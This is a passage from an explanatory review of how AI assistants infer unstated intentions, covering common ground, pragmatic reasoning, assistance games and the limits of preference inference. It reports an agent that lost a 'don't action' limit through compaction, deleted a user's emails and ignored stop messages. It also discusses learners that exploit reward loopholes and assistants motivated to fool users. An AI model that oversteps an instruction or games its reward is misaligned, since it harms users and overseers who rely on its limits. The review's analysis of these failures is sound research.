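| 1 | 100 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 82 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 25 | 36 |
| 3 | 40 | 36.3 | 52.3 | 13 | 18 |
| 4 | 30 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 9 | 17 |

Predicting the request before acting helped the small network at every level and GPT-4 Turbo at every level except the first. An optional stage, in which the network first predicts which part of the person's overall plan they want help with, raised the Level 4 score from 42.7% to 51.0%. But it lowered the Level 1 score to 72.0% and made no difference at Levels 2 and 3.

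The small network beat people at Levels 3 and 4, but this probably reflects the benchmark more than social understanding. The network had trained on the benchmark's own episodes and could learn what the simulated people in them tend to want, while the human participants and GPT-4 Turbo relied on expectations formed elsewhere.

The person may also keep acting after giving the instruction. Min and colleagues had a simulated robot explore a house, then moved some objects and gave it a request with a hint, such as "I will be in the bathroom washing my face". They scored each attempt out of 100 for success and for how direct the route was. A planner built on GPT-4o, with perfect information about what was in view, scored 74 to 81 when the object and its destination stayed in place. It scored 49 to 60 when the person had moved the object, and 29 to 38 when it had to bring the object to a person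 who was walking away.

When people moved around, the planner's main difficulty was recognising when it had enough information. If the hint fitted several rooms, following the person made sense, and the planner succeeded 75% of the time. If the hint fitted only one room, it usually followed the person anyway. Min and colleagues counted following for too long as a failure, so its success rate on those tasks was 15%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but any learner that uses context has to decide when to stop gathering it.

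### Requirements that nobody states

Sometimes the learner has to look for the missing context in its surroundings. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 language models on 205 requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's earphones. Connecting the earphones does what the user asked, but each person then hears only half of the stereo sound. The agent also has to combine the channels, correct a setting that makes one side louder, and restart the podcast if these changes pause it.

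The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure understates how well models handle ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, and newer models have since appeared. In 156 attempts where the agent met only some of the requirements but could have found the information it needed, a common mistake was acting without checking things like the calendar or the current settings.

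A learner may also infer a requirement but not act on it. *TestJack* points out that training that rewards agents for passing tests gives them no credit for behaviour the tests don't check, and that developers often instruct coding agents to make minimal changes. So a missing feature is weak evidence that the agent misunderstood the request.

### When the learner is wrong about what the speaker knows

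The 0.6 in the blue square example depends on two strong assumptions. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* states that both people know what the three objects are and that the speaker has only four words to choose from. A small change to either assumption can alter or reverse the answer.

If the speaker can't see the green square, "square" identifies the blue square just as well as "circle" identifies the circle, so "blue" favours neither and the listener should give each a probability of 50%. If the speaker doesn't know the word "circle", they have to say "blue" when they mean the circle, and the probability of the circle is 2/3. A listener who wrongly assumes that the speaker knows the word will still give the blue square a probability of 60%.

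The listener can also overlook something the speaker could have said. If "blue square" is as easy to say as "blue", a speaker who means the square will say just "blue" only a quarter of the time, so the circle becomes the better guess, with a probability of 57%. A person giving a real instruction can choose from countless sentences, and a learner can compare the chosen one with only a few others.

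Mistakes about common ground are especially troublesome when the speaker makes them. The manager who wants Friday's meeting moved may wrongly believe that the agent knows about the trip from Monday to Wednesday. The agent may choose Monday, reasoning that a manager who cared about the day would have named one. That reasoning would be sound if the manager knew that the trip wasn't on the calendar. A purely literal agent that treated every day as equally possible would at least not mistake the manager's silence for a sign that any day will do.

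People adjust for what they think a speaker is capable of. They tend to infer an unstated meaning from an ambiguous message when they think an adult is speaking, but to take the same message more literally when they think a child is. A learner could make similar adjustments if it tracked what its teacher knows and what the teacher believes they both know.

### How often language models check

People catch many mismatches of this kind by checking as they go. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured whether language models do the same. They took 300 conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation to charity. For each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write its own reply, given the same conversation up to that point. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements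 such as "I see". The model's replies were 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain one of these. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns, and the model did so in 0.6%. The team also found that training models on people's preferences between answers made them use such questions and acknowledgements less.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and those conversations were between people. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%, so the paper says that models clarify a third as often as humans. But users and assistants have different roles. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, mostly for tasks such as bookings, the human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns.

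The logs contain stronger evidence of problems. Users corrected a misunderstanding by the model in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for users talking to human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed, so the gaps can't be attributed entirely to the models. Problems also tended to continue. In one set of logs, 12% of users' first turns signalled a problem, for example by rewording an earlier request, but after one such turn the chance that the next would too was 30%.

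Agents that remember earlier conversations can also treat a proposal as agreed when the user never accepted it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant proposes to decline future sales pitches and the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should ask before declining it, but if the user had accepted the proposal, it should decline without asking. The team built pairs of histories that differed only in the user's response and gave credit only when an agent handled both correctly. The best score across four small models and several memory systems was 23%.

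Giving the agents the full history hardly helped. Reminding them of what the assistant had proposed often made matters worse, and in one setup the agent carried out 53% of the ignored proposals, up from 26%. Labelling each proposal as accepted or unaccepted raised one model's score from 7% to 41%. In Clark's terms, the agents had a record of what someone had said but made poor use of the evidence about whether anyone had accepted it.

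### Instructions lost from an agent's memory

An agent can also lose common ground. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long task the agent has to shorten its record of the work. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual method, compaction, in which the agent replaces the record with a summary or selected parts of it and works only from that.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting e-mails, and Fortune (2026) reported that she had to run to her computer to stop it. In a message that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, she explained that the larger inbox had triggered compaction, which "lost my original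 instruction".

Compaction may be only part of the explanation. The agent also kept going after Yue sent it several new messages telling it to stop. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but wondered whether she had missed one.

Compaction tends to lose limits like Yue's. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. About 81% survived. Compaction lost 6.2% of the requirements for what the software should do, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a software requirement from the code it has already written, but it can't recover an instruction to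 ask before deleting anything that way, because the code contains no record of it.

After such a loss, the agent has an instruction with no stated limits, which a cooperative reader would normally take to mean that the teacher set none. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) observes that an agent that doesn't know what compaction removed has little reason to look for it. Some systems warn the agent. Pi, for example, begins each shortened record with a notice that it summarizes an earlier conversation, but the notice can't identify which instructions are missing.

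## Modelling how the teacher teaches

A cooperative reader who takes silence to mean "no limits" assumes that the teacher would have mentioned any limits. Learning from examples or praise also depends on what the teacher would have done if they had meant something else, because people act differently when they know someone is learning from them.

### Showing a task and doing it

Someone who cooks a chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on. Someone teaching a beginner may make sure the beginner sees the hand-washing, to show that raw meat mustn't touch other food. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), use this example to introduce a model of how people choose demonstrations. The model starts with an observer who applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the person is only doing the task. The teacher then favours demonstrations that would lead this observer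 to the true goal:

P(demonstration | goal) ∝ P_observer(goal | demonstration)^α

This model has the same structure as the speaker and listener model, with movements in place of words. When α is 0, the teacher picks a demonstration at random, and as α grows, the teacher settles on the most informative one. For example, "2, 2, 2" and "2, 18, 202" are both lists of even numbers, and random draws from a fixed set would produce them equally often. But a beginner who saw the first list would probably conclude that "even number" means "the number 2", so a teacher trying to be informative would choose the second.

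In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a small grid with three marked squares, one of which held a reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching the reward, and others, the teachers, for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching the square reveals where the reward is, but the teachers still tended to pick routes that ruled out the other squares early. For two of the squares, they did so on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The teachers swerved more often on the way to the remaining square, which the model had not predicted.

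The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people teaching it wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones that were always safe, and walked in loops. The teachers returned to squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. A loop over orange and purple gives an observer strong evidence that both colours are safe, because it is hard to explain otherwise. Looping lost no points in this game, and the two groups won about the same number.

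Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that people are only doing the task. The program inferred the true reward function more accurately from the people who were teaching.

### Praise and punishment as messages

A reinforcement learner treats feedback as a score to maximise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give feedback that suits such a learner. In their example, an owner wants her dog Fido to follow a path into the house, and gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. Fido learns the route if he takes each biscuit to mean "that was the right move", but if he only wants biscuits, he does better by walking back and forth along the path and never going in.

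Suppose a step forward earns 1 point, a step backward loses half a point, and the path takes four steps. Walking the path once earns 4 points. Stepping back and then forward again adds half a point, so a learner that values later points as much as earlier ones has a reason to keep going back. The owner could remove this loophole by rewarding only the final step, or by punishing backward steps more heavily.

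In the first experiment, participants rated 24 separate moves by virtual dogs on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (a few treats). They also judged which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would like. According to these judgements, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that would make some circular route worth repeating. One six-step loop, which went up the path and back through a forbidden garden, earned an average of 1.20 points.

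The participants didn't all mean the same thing by their feedback. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. The second group seems to have meant something closer to "you may walk here", so a learner that interpreted their praise as "that was the right move" would also misunderstand it.

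People gradually gave a dog smaller rewards as it appeared to improve over several days. After seven days of perfect performance, the average total reward for the six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero, but people still rewarded the individual steps along the path.

In a third set of experiments, people taught programs that actually learned from their feedback. Some maximised reward, and others used the feedback to infer which route the teacher wanted. When the programs sometimes explored at random, people could teach both kinds to stay on the path but could teach the whole task only to those that inferred the route. The teachers didn't give smaller rewards to programs that exploited them. Simulated teachers that rewarded only a correct finish and punished mistakes taught the whole task to every program, so reward maximisers could learn it.

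Feedback also depends on what the learner has been doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed people a virtual dog that behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two attempts. On the third attempt, the dog always took the same acceptable but roundabout route. On average, people praised the first step of this route when it improved on earlier bad behaviour and criticized it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, their feedback averaged 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

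MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of that action − value of what the learner usually does

Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle route has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise if the learner usually takes the worst route, but its advantage is 2 − 3 = −1 if the learner usually takes the best one. In that second case, the best route has an advantage of 3 − 3 = 0, so praise for it fades even though the learner is doing nothing wrong. People don't follow this formula exactly. When a dog repeats its usual acceptable step, that step has an advantage of 0, but people gave it −18.3.

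A learner that treats each piece of feedback as the fixed value of an action can therefore forget what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot running TAMER, an earlier program that learns in this way. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, so they gave it one small reward. It then moved forward, because the small reward had lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. Their program, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any positive feedback makes an action more likely. It learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the program worked.

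People also seem to expect the message in a punishment to matter more than the pain. In the experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expected harmless punishments that convey a message to work as well as harmful ones.

### A game with one shared payoff

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the teacher and the learner into a single mathematical model to correct two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from a person's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. Second, the method assumes that people act efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

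Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, although only the human knows the reward function. The game consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the players act
- a set of possible goals, written θ, and a reward function R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)
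- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a random θ that only the human sees. On each turn, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Because they share a payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though neither activity is rewarded separately.

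Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that acting like an expert isn't always the best way to teach. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly more valuable. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects this kind of expert concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot then makes.

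By the same arithmetic, such a lesson is worthwhile when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Making one of each leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ), which is smaller when θ is above the lower limit. By symmetry, making one of each beats making two paperclips when θ is below the upper limit. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

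Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid for 500 random sets of preferences. An expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there. A teacher who took the robot's learning into account visited other rewarding areas too, and the robot then inferred the preferences more accurately and earned more reward.

The best strategies for the whole game are easier to find than in most games with hidden information, because the players need to track only the state and the robot's current beliefs about θ. But the calculation assumes that both players can agree on their strategies before the game begins, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement.

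### Literal and pedagogic teachers

A robot that can't agree with its teacher on a strategy has to guess what kind of teacher it has. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two kinds of teacher, literal and pedagogic, and the learner suited to each.

A literal teacher simply pursues the goal, and a literal learner infers the goal by assuming that its teacher is literal. A pedagogic teacher chooses actions that would inform a literal learner, and a pedagogic learner assumes that its teacher is pedagogic. This reasoning could continue through further levels, starting with a teacher who plans for a pedagogic learner.

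In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows the pavement is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed too.

| Teacher | If grass is allowed | If grass is not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Grass or pavement, equally often | Always pavement |
| Pedagogic | Always grass | Always pavement |

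If the person walks on the grass, both learners know that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, the literal learner calculates:

P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

The pedagogic learner expects a teacher to use the grass whenever it can, so its calculation gives 0:

P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 0) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1) = 0

Each learner makes a different mistake when it is wrong about the teacher. A literal learner with a pedagogic teacher makes the correct best guess but is less certain than it could be. It still gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed, although the teacher's choice of the pavement should have ruled that out.

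A pedagogic learner with a literal teacher draws too strong a conclusion. If the grass is allowed, this teacher still takes the pavement half the time for no particular reason, and the learner then becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. It can't correct this mistake even if the teacher walks on the grass the next day, because it has already ruled out the only rule that would explain that. If the learner allowed for some noise in the teacher's choices, it would avoid probabilities of exactly zero but would still be overconfident.

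### Which wrong assumption does more harm

Milli and Dragan prove that the second of these mismatches is never better than the first, in any game with a shared payoff. Write T₀ and T₁ for the literal and pedagogic teachers, L₀ and L₁ for the literal and pedagogic learners, and U for the payoff a pair receives. Then:

U(T₁, L₁) ≥ U(T₁, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₁)

The proof has one line for each inequality:

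1. L₁ is the best possible response to T₁, so U(T₁, L₁) ≥ U(T₁, L₀).
2. T₁ does at least as well as T₀ when paired with L₀, so U(T₁, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₀).
3. L₀ is the best possible response to T₀, so U(T₀, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₁).

The proof holds even if the pedagogic teacher is irrational, in whatever way, as long as trying to teach a literal learner doesn't make the result worse than not trying.

The grass example illustrates the ranking. We measure each learner's error as the squared difference between the probability it assigns to the grass being allowed and the truth, which is 1 if the grass is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. The table gives each learner's average error when the two are equally likely.

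| Teacher | Learner | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1/18 |
| Literal | Literal | 1/6 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1/4 |

When the teacher really is pedagogic, a pedagogic learner does at least as well as a literal one and often better, so the theorem doesn't establish that a learner should always be literal. The choice depends on how common each kind of teacher is and how serious each mistake is. In the grass example, the pedagogic learner has the lower average error if more than 60% of teachers are pedagogic, and otherwise the literal learner does.

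### A test on people's demonstrations

To find out what happens with real teachers, Milli and Dragan used the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*, in which sixty people had either just done the task or tried to teach it. Each learner watched a demonstration and guessed which of the eight possible reward functions was the true one. Both used models of human behaviour that cognitive scientists had already fitted to this kind of data.

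As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Expecting teaching therefore brought no measurable benefit, even when people were trying to teach.

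The pedagogic learner did have an advantage in simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as its model predicted, so the problem must come from some difference between the model and real people. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach had acted literally. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, while the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach.

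They then simulated a group in which only 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogic model. The pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

In a second simulation, each person mixed the two styles, acting pedagogically at some steps and literally at others. The best single estimate for the whole group was an even mix, and with that mix the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time. When each person had their own estimated mix, the learner's accuracy was again 90%. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

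These differences explain only part of the result. At 90%, the pedagogic learner would have beaten the literal learner on the same simulated teachers, but it did not beat it with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal learner is less affected by them. Their evidence comes from one game and a few dozen people. These people had been told that another person would learn from their moves, and people may teach a robot differently.

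### When a better prediction gives a worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people by having it assume a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour. This mixture predicted people's moves much better than either model alone, but it did not improve the learner's inferences about their goals.

They also constructed an example in which a model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring goals. A teacher has one of two goals, A or B, and takes one of three actions. The table shows how often each combination occurred in nine observations and the probabilities that two models assign to the actions.

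| | Goal | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations | B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model | A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model | B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model | A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second model | B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the nine observed actions gives (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for the first model and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for the second. The observed behaviour is therefore four times as probable under the first model as under the second.

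Now let a learner use each model to infer the goals, treating A and B as equally probable beforehand. Action 1 always reveals goal A and action 3 always reveals goal B, so only the three cases of action 2 matter. The first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 in those cases, and the probability it assigns to the three true goals is (1/2)³ = 1/8. The second model gives goal A a probability of 1/3 and goal B a probability of 2/3. Its result is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, which is larger. (At least one copy of the paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the comparison, but the tables give 2.)

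The learner's prior treated the two goals as equally probable, although goal B occurred twice as often as goal A. The second model's mistake about behaviour happened to compensate for this mistake in the prior. With a prior that matched the observations, the first model would also score 4/27 and the second would score lower, at 16/125.

Even with the right prior, a model that better predicts the teacher's behaviour may not help a learner infer the teacher's goal. The model may have improved only at predicting things the teacher would do whatever the goal was, such as pausing before each move, which reveal nothing about the goal. To find out whether a teacher model is good enough, designers should therefore test how well a learner infers goals with it.

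### The case for expecting the teacher to teach

Interpreting a teacher literally also has a drawback, which can be serious when the teacher has no other way to explain what they want. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argue that people are so good at inferring what others are thinking, and so used to being understood, that robots should make use of this. In their model, the person chooses informative actions only because a robot that knows the goal will be more useful.

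In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. Both recipes use tomatoes and bread, but only the salad uses spinach. The person waits for one turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to infer what they want. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make the soup.

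Fisac and colleagues compared a literal pair with a pedagogic pair when there were four possible recipes. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal as β rises and the person's choices get closer to optimal.

| Pair | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The pedagogic pair did about as well with an imperfectly rational person (β = 2.5) as the literal pair did with a perfectly rational one. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a much faster way to solve such games. This let them study larger problems, in which the simulated person again taught the robot, and the robot achieved more by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

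These results don't contradict Milli and Dragan's. The simulated person in the pedagogic pair behaves just as the robot expects, so the kitchen experiment measures the benefit of correctly expecting a person to teach, but not the harm when that expectation is wrong.

Fisac and colleagues identify a further problem, which arises even when both sides are trying to communicate. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue seems natural, but the theory also permits pressing blue for red, which works equally well if both sides expect it. A robot that assumes the wrong convention will bring the wrong object every time. People usually avoid this by choosing the convention that stands out, so a robot would need to know which one stands out to people.

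Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them assume more about their teachers. *Showing versus Doing* gives this some support, since a standard program that did not model teaching still learned more from people who were trying to teach it. A person can also adjust to a simple learner more easily, because they can predict what it will conclude.

### Assistance games at larger scale

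Researchers now often call these shared-payoff games assistance games. For years they studied only tiny ones, with at most about 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both get 1 point for a correct change to a block and lose 1 point for an incorrect one.

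A common reinforcement learning method did badly at this. Its assistant had to learn to guess the plan while also learning to act on its guesses. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant then simulates many sequences of moves and scores each one by its average reward across the house plans that are possible under the network's predictions. In simulation, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

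Training the assistant requires a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways to model one. Two models pursued the goal almost optimally, which made them poor models of people. After three minutes they had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. Three others imitated recordings of people and predicted individual actions best, but their small errors built up, and over a whole game they fell behind real people.

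The last three models combined imitation with planning. They predicted individual actions slightly less accurately than the imitators but built at a realistic pace, and assistants trained with them generally worked best with the other simulated people. As in Milli and Dragan's experiments, the model that predicted people's actions most accurately was not the most useful to a learner.

This approach doesn't require the designer to decide in advance whether people are literal or pedagogic. If people in the recordings did things to guide an assistant, a model that imitates them can learn to do the same. However, the sample was small, with five people playing 18 games, and only half of the games included a human assistant.

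Real people also needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others itself.

Building a house from a plan is easier to interpret than most requests. The participants saw the finished house as a transparent outline in the game, so they knew exactly what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human judgements of its actions, as language models are, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

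They do propose a way to train language models through assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task and talk with the assistant. After the conversation, another model that knew the task would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it would have less reason to fool the user because the user's approval wouldn't determine its reward. In a coding task, hidden tests could check the assistant's work instead. Writing tasks and tests that capture what people want would still be a problem.

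Later work has begun to adapt the games to conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the fixed list of possible goals. Its assistant keeps a set of goals written in ordinary language, with a probability for each, and revises them as the conversation goes on. People can read these goals and see how uncertain the assistant is.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who both learn as they repeatedly play a game together. It gives efficient methods by which their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely accepted assumption in complexity theory is false. The 63% guarantee applies when the person also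 follows one of these methods, but people who use an assistant have their own ways of learning.

An assistant therefore still depends on a model of its user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. An assistant can't observe that directly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) deliberately gives the assistant an inaccurate model of the simulated user it has to help, since an assistant will never have a perfect model of a real person.

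## Telling a teacher's mistakes from a teacher's wishes

People also make mistakes. Suppose the manager types, "Book a call with Dana at 6 a.m." The manager may have meant 6 p.m., or may really want 6 a.m., perhaps because Dana lives in Singapore. Suppose that out of 1,000 calls, the manager wants 5 at 6 a.m. and 50 at 6 p.m., and mixes up a.m. and p.m. 2% of the time. The agent should expect 4.9 correct requests for 6 a.m. and 1 mistaken one, so there is an 83% chance that the manager meant 6 a.m. If the manager mixed them up 20% of the time, the chance would be only 29%.

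The agent therefore needs to know how often the manager slips. It could count past slips only if it knew which requests were slips, which would require knowing what the manager had wanted.

### One choice with several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't separate a person's mistakes from their wishes using behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

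Suppose a person can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. All of these descriptions fit:

| Planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes tea whatever it is worth | Anything | Anything | Tea |

The person who always takes the worst option prefers coffee and so reliably fails to get it. For anyone, we can construct a double like this, with opposite preferences but the same behavior. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two reversals cancel out. A planner that ignores values behaves the same way under every reward function, so any reward function can fit the behavior.

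Watching the person for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning go away if the learner watches an optimal person in enough different environments. This ambiguity remains, because a perfectly perverse tea-hater acts like a tea-lover in every environment. The possible harm is also large, because whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the largest shortfall possible.

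### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the person's policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the planner produces the person's actions whatever the reward function is. In another, the reward function gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which implies that the person never makes a mistake.

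A sensible description needs more information because it has to separate bias from preference. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy includes the prices people would pay, but not how much the irrelevant number changed each price. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd pairs. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has defined "sensible" precisely enough to prove it.

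The argument about the reversed pair also has a gap. The reversed pair's program is the same length as the original's to within a small constant, but under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves the probability. A difference of only ten bits would therefore favour the shorter program by 1,024 to 1, and the shorter program might be the right one. If the conjecture is correct, though, the absurd pairs are simpler than both the original and the reversed pair.

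### Assumptions that people share

A learner therefore needs beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the learner can't get them from observation alone. One example is "people usually choose what they like", which rules out the interpretation that someone who always takes tea prefers coffee. The noisily rational choice rule is a much stronger assumption.

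Even assuming that someone is rational may not be enough, as their poker example shows. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Seeing how Alice reached her decision could show which goal she had, but only to an observer who knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

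People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. A natural reply is that a language model can learn these assumptions, along with other shared priors, from human writing, which is full of remarks that identify mistakes, such as "Sorry, I meant Thursday."

The theorem also covers what people say about their mistakes, because speech is a kind of behaviour. Someone who loves coffee but always acts against their own preferences would ask for tea and then praise it. To learn anything from such remarks, a learner has to assume that people are mostly sincere, which is a normative assumption. But it is a modest one, and it lets the learner use a great deal of evidence about everything else. The theorem shows that a learner has to start with some assumptions,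 but not that these are hard to supply.

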